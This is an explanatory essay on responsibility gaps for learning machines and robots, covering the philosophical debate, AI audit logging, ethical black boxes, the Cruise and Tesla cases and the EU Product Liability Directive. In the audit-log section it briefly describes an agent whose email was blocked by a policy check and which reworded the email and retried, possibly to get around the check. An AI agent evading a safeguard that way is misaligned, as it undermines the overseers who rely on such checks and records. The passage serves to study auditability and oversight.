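Rules on shared liability help an injured person only if somebody is liable. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn would increasingly cause harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. Philosophers have since disputed almost every step of his argument. Investigators and courts more often face cases in which somebody is probably responsible for what a robot did, but the evidence is incomplete or the company under suspicion has it.

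### Matthias's argument

With one premise that Matthias leaves to others, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine can't predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. So they are not responsible for what it does.
4. The machine can't be responsible either.
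5. So nobody is.

Premise 1 combines the epistemic condition with a control condition. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes these as the two requirements philosophers usually accept.

Matthias defends premise 2 by describing how programming has changed. The operating manual of an ordinary machine transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator, because she can learn from it what the machine will do. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible. No manual can describe behaviour that a machine will learn after it is sold. A programmer who wrote every line of a program can inspect and correct it, but one who trained a neural network can find out what it has stored only by testing it. If the network keeps learning while it works, her test results go out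 of date. It also learns by trial and error, so she has to let it make some errors.

In one of his examples, a vehicle on Mars stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses them to choose its route. It falls into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle collected the data itself after it landed. In another, an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, learns that galloping saves battery power, and injures a small child.

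Matthias says little about whether the machine could be responsible, because he is concerned with the people who make and use it. Readers who agree with Himma or Véliz that blame requires a mind will accept premise 4, so the dispute is mostly about whether those people are responsible.

Matthias also accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician steers a Mars vehicle by remote control, with a 20-minute delay and a sandstorm blocking the view, and loses it, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. A critic can ask why the robot dog's collision isn't another accident of this kind. Matthias answers that such cases will become common, because we rely on learning machines for tasks that simpler ones can't do. That is a good reason to worry about the number of harms nobody answers for, but it doesn't show that each one is a new kind of moral problem.

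### Answering for a risk

Premise 2 does not distinguish predicting a particular event from foreseeing a kind of event. The maker of the robot dog could not have known that it would hit this child on this afternoon, but did know that it would run around in homes with children and would change the way it ran.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company sells 10,000 robot dogs, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of injuring a child on any given day. The company should expect about 36 injuries a year, though it can't predict any individual one. The company has complete control over whether to limit the dog's speed, and if a limit would prevent nine in ten of these injuries, leaving it out means about 33 more every year.

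Matthias dismisses statistical knowledge of this kind in a footnote because it can't rule out errors. But people can be responsible for harm they weren't certain they would cause, as when a drunk driver hits someone. In another footnote, Matthias concedes that the maker of a learning lift might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but calls this "a different point", though it may matter most to someone the lift has injured.

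Peter Königs (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps*, challenges those who believe in responsibility gaps to specify when they occur and why they would be so bad. If people can answer for a risk they knowingly imposed on others, many supposed gaps disappear. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and deny that there are any. They distinguish a machine's operators from its enablers, such as its designers, manufacturers and regulators. A driverless car has no operator, but if it crashes because its engineers were negligent, they are indirectly to blame, just as a drunk driver is for having got into the car. If nobody imposed an unacceptable risk, the crash was an accident, like one that happens when the sun blinds a careful driver.

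Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is self-contradictory. They define such a gap as a case where blame is fitting for what a machine did but no human can be blamed. If blame is fitting, they say, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible. They conclude that blame can't be both fitting and impossible.

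This works against their definition but not against every other. *Responsibility gaps*, an overview of the debate, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can attribute under the leading theories and how much we strongly intuit that someone should bear. Such a mismatch is clearly possible, since either the theories or the intuitions could be mistaken. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks have a separate reply to the intuitions, which is that a machine without moral agency is more like a young child, whom we don't blame, than a responsible adult. They are answering the common reasoning that someone must be to blame for what a machine did because a human who did the same thing would be.

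The comparison with a child is a good reason not to blame the robot dog, but we also don't let young children drive. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say there is a "control gap" when a machine has less control than it should and so exposes others to unacceptable risk. The people who build and regulate the machine have a duty to close that gap, even before anyone has been hurt. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest that we might tolerate less risk from machines than from people, because we forgive some flaws as part of being human.

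Matthias's argument holds only in the case where everyone took reasonable care and a child was injured anyway. Nobody may be to blame, but the child's parents could still ask who will pay for her treatment and what went wrong. Neither request depends on finding someone to blame.

### Blame, explanation and duty

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias identified only one of four problems:

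- A gap in culpability exists when nobody deserves blame for a wrong, for example because no individual could have predicted or prevented an avoidable crash.
- A gap in moral accountability exists when people can't explain their own conduct to one another, like a doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for her diagnosis.
- A gap in public accountability exists when officials can't explain their decisions to citizens, perhaps because a private company's software shaped them.
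- A gap in active responsibility exists when the people who design or use a system are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or unable or unmotivated to fulfil it.

They add that learning machines are only one cause. Large bureaucracies and companies already spread decisions over so many people that none of them seems to be at fault. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

A remedy for one of these gaps can leave the others open. If an insurer pays the child's medical bills, her parents still have no explanation. If the manufacturer explains exactly how the dog learned to gallop, its engineers may still think that safety is another department's job. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against expecting a new liability rule or a more explainable program to solve everything. They also argue that culpability in particular matters in practice, because people who can always excuse themselves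 have less incentive to be careful, and victims who can't find a legitimate target for their anger may blame a scapegoat.

Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, focuses on the people who are owed an explanation. A decade earlier he was willing to ascribe "virtual" responsibility to robots that appear responsible, but here he assumes that only humans can be responsible, so they must answer for what their machines do. He notes that Aristotle lists the instrument a person is using among the things she may be ignorant of. A judge who relies on a program's estimate that a prisoner will reoffend, without knowing how the program reached it, doesn't fully know what she is doing. She also can't give the prisoner the reasons he is entitled to ask for.

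The two failures are separate, since the judge might understand the program perfectly and refuse to discuss it, leaving only the prisoner without an explanation. Coeckelbergh doesn't demand a complete account of the causes, which we don't expect from people either. A good explanation is limited to what the affected person wants and needs to know. He proposes asking the people a system might affect what kind of explanation they would want.

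A manufacturer may be unable to explain why a learned controller made a particular movement, but it can still tell an injured child's parents what it tested, what risks it knew about and why it sold a robot whose movements it couldn't explain. People made those decisions and had reasons for them. *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* argues that a person who bases a decision on a system's recommendation needs an explanation of that recommendation to be responsible for her decision. A nurse who follows an unexplained recommendation might therefore have an excuse, unless her ignorance is culpable because she should have refused to rely on it.

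### When someone is responsible but nobody can show it

Suppose a hospital technician switches off a robot's bump sensor because its alarms annoy her, and the robot then breaks a visitor's wrist. She is to blame because she knew the danger and could have avoided it. If the robot kept no record of the change and she says nothing, the hospital lacks the evidence to identify her, but she is still responsible.

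Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, recommends replacing the single idea of a responsibility gap with two. One, the epistemic responsibility gap, is the difficulty of identifying who is to blame. The other concerns control held by the wrong agents or by nobody. (Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, study a third, formal gap, which depends on whether any single agent could have guaranteed a better outcome.) Veluwenkamp's distinction matters because the two gaps need different remedies. Better records would identify the technician, but they would not help if the hospital had given nobody the job of checking the sensors.

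Evidence gaps grow with the number of people and parts involved. Coeckelbergh discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Those who might be responsible included the software developers, the car's manufacturer, Uber, the person in the car, the pedestrian and the state that regulated the test. He adds a problem of "many things" to the problem of many hands. A faulty sensor may do harm only in combination with another company's software, and investigators then have to find out who was responsible for each part and for the connection between them. Some of the people they ask will have reason to misrepresent their own contribution. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. If so, each responsible party can blame several others.

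A pedestrian knocked over by a delivery robot may not know whose robot it was. Høystad (2026), in *FIT guidelines*, advises designers to label the robot with the operating company's name, readable from several angles, and a phone number that reaches someone with actual control of the robot whenever it is on the street. In a survey of 62 people, participants found pictures of robots that followed the guidelines significantly more acceptable than pictures of robots that did not, but the phone number is useful to the pedestrian even if it doesn't make her like the robot.

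An investigator who has found the company also needs its records. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines what those records must contain for software agents that send messages, make payments and delete files. It lists five conditions for a defensible verdict: the record must show what happened, in what context, whether the agent's actions complied with the rules and who was responsible, and it must be trustworthy.

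A modest theorem covers rules that a program can check. If a rule depends on information that no relevant log entry has a place for, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent broke the rule. Suppose a hospital forbids its robot to carry a sedative without a doctor's approval. If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from it whether any trip was allowed, even if it records 10,000 trips in perfect detail.

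In one of Nian and colleagues' examples, a log shows that an agent read customer records and then sent an email. The log leaves out that a policy check had blocked an earlier version of the email, that the agent changed the text and tried again, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without those steps, an auditor can't tell whether the agent was doing ordinary work or trying to get around the check.

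A log's reliability also depends on how well it is protected from tampering. Nian and colleagues distinguish four kinds of record: those that anyone can change unnoticed; those whose entries nobody can delete or reorder; those in which each entry is mathematically linked to the one before, so that altering one breaks the chain; and those with a digital signature that an outsider can verify. In their tests, checking actions in advance and keeping tamper-evident records added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. That is short enough for most software, but a robot producing several video streams would have much more data to store.

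### The ethical black box

*The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, 2017) proposes that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously record sensor data and relevant information about the robot's internal state, so that investigators could work out how and why an accident happened.

In 2022, Winfield and colleagues proposed an open standard for data recorders in social robots, which interact with people in places such as homes and care centres. The recorder can be a separate device or a piece of software. It securely stores sensor readings, the actions of motors and other moving parts, and the control program's decisions. The standard is a first draft for discussion, so manufacturers are not obliged to follow it.

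The same group has staged mock accidents to develop methods of investigation. In one scenario, an elderly woman lives at home with a robot that fetches drinks, reminds her to take her medicine and calls for help if she stops moving. A neighbour finds her collapsed. The robot has not called anyone and is wandering about, apparently aimlessly. Her family wants to know whether the robot caused the fall, made things worse or merely failed to help. Volunteers play the people involved, and the investigators compare their accounts with the robot's data, much as air accident investigators combine interviews with recordings.

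In that scenario, a good log could show whether the robot detected that the woman had stopped moving and whether it tried to call. A failed connection is a different fault from a failure to notice her. But if the log contains no detection, the robot may have missed her or the recorder may have failed to save the detection. A log also records what the sensors reported, which may be wrong. The hospital robot's log would show "saline" because that is what its scanner read.

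Intention is harder to establish from a log because, on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, it depends on the agent's preferences, and a log may record only what the robot did. If the log also records the robot's goal and the values it assigned to the alternatives, investigators can often calculate the rest of what the definition requires. With a learned controller, however, the recorded "decision" may be only a set of motor commands. Investigators would then need a working copy of the controller to run in the situation the log describes, changing one fact at a time.

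A robot's log also does not show what people knew. If the manufacturer had received complaints that the alarm failed on weak connections and decided not to fix it, the evidence would be in its emails and test reports. An investigator with only the log would know how the alarm failed, but not whether anyone was to blame.

### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driver left the scene. The taxi braked but hit her before stopping. It then started to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

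Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to examine the car. Their report, which Cruise published in January 2024, explains why the car moved a second time. The car had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. One of its cameras showed the woman's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them, but it did not classify or track her as a pedestrian after the impact.

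Pulling over was therefore a sensible way to clear the road given the car's stored estimate of what had happened, but it was the wrong thing to do given the information from its cameras. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed that some kind of collision had occurred and would not have driven on without checking. Anyone looking for a person to blame for the dragging would need to find out what the engineers knew about the collision detector and about people trapped under cars, which the recording doesn't show.

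Cruise lost its permission to operate because of its dealings with regulators. Employees who already knew about the dragging met several agencies the next day. According to Quinn Emanuel, they meant to rely on the full video to show it, but poor internet connections interfered in some of the meetings, and the employees did not mention the dragging aloud. The California Department of Motor Vehicles said it saw footage only up to the first stop and learned of the second movement from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise's written report to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, also left out the dragging.

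Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and accepted a $500,000 fine. NHTSA had already imposed a separate $1.5 million penalty.

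General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024 and absorbed what was left of Cruise in 2025. The agreement with prosecutors defers the criminal charge for three years, so it is due to run until November 2027.

The car had recorded nearly everything a regulator could have wanted to know about its movements. An ethical black box would have added little unless the agencies could obtain its contents directly, because the gap in their evidence came from what the company chose to send and point out. That choice is also much easier to judge morally than the dragging, because the people who wrote the report knew what had happened and could have included it.

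### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot steers and controls speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo, who had been standing beside the vehicle. McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed.

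The dispute over data began long before the trial, when the plaintiffs wanted what the car had recorded around the time of the crash and Tesla said it could not find it. An expert for the plaintiffs then recovered data from the car's computer indicating that, within minutes of the crash, the car had sent video and other recordings to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the evidence. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly believed it did not have the recordings.

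The recordings could show what the car had detected and whether it had warned the driver, but not whether Tesla should have let drivers use Autopilot on such a road or had led them to expect too much of it. McGee testified that he had trusted the system to brake if something was in the way. Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash by taking his eyes off the road and pressing the accelerator.

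On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee, who had settled with the plaintiffs separately. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said after the verdict that it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

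Unlike the degrees of responsibility in the formal accounts, a jury's 33% is a share of the cost of a harm. These shares must add up to 100%, whereas Chockler and Halpern's degrees need not. The 33% also doesn't measure blame, because a jury can find a design defective without finding that any particular engineer acted badly. The punitive damages are closer to a measure of blame because they are meant to punish, but they are a judgement of the company and don't identify who in it made the wrong decision.

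The plaintiffs got the recordings because they had the physical computer and could afford an expert who knew how to extract them. If the crash had destroyed the computer, the jury might have heard a very different case, although Tesla's responsibility would have been the same.

### Who bears the cost of missing evidence

Unlike a philosopher, a court can't suspend judgement indefinitely, so it needs a rule for deciding who loses when neither side can prove what happened. Normally the claimant loses, which is hard on them when the defendant holds all the data.

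The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) changes that rule for defective products. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. A robot sold earlier stays under the 1985 directive, even if it injures someone years later. The new directive counts software as a product and lets individuals claim for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data.

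The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless or knew about the defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a court has to take into account the product's ability to keep learning after sale. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes. Under this rule, the maker of the galloping robot dog could not escape liability simply by showing that nobody had predicted the gallop. Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together, but his premise about knowledge and control doesn't hold for this kind of liability.

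Suppose a delivery robot sold in 2027 swerves and breaks a man's leg. If he presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has, such as the robot's log. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The manufacturer can request evidence from him in the same way.

The court must then presume that the robot was defective in any of three situations:

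- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the man shows that the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury;
- the robot obviously malfunctioned in normal or foreseeable use.

If the court accepts that the robot was defective and that the injury is typical of that defect, it must presume that the defect caused the injury.

A claimant may get the complete log and still be unable to make sense of it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for him, but he shows that a defect or its causal role is likely, the court must presume what he has shown to be likely. The preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

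Under the directive, unlike under Blackstone consistency, withheld evidence counts against the manufacturer, so a manufacturer that refuses to hand over a log can lose the case. But manufacturers only have to disclose evidence they have, so this does not help the injured man if the company never recorded anything. He would then probably have to rely on the presumption about obvious malfunctions or the one about excessive difficulty. Lawmakers would need a separate rule to require robots to keep logs.

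Manufacturers can still escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, although member states may restrict this defence. They can also argue that the defect probably didn't exist when they sold the robot, but not if it came from software they still controlled, including updates.

Presuming that the robot was defective is a fair way to allocate costs, because the manufacturer has the data, can buy insurance and can spread the expense over all its customers. But it would be an unfair way to assign blame. Suppose a manufacturer loses 100 cases on this presumption, and in 20 of them the robot was not defective. Making it pay in all 100 may be acceptable because that compensates the people in the other 80. But blaming an engineer who designed the part presumed defective would require evidence about what she knew and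 what she could have done.
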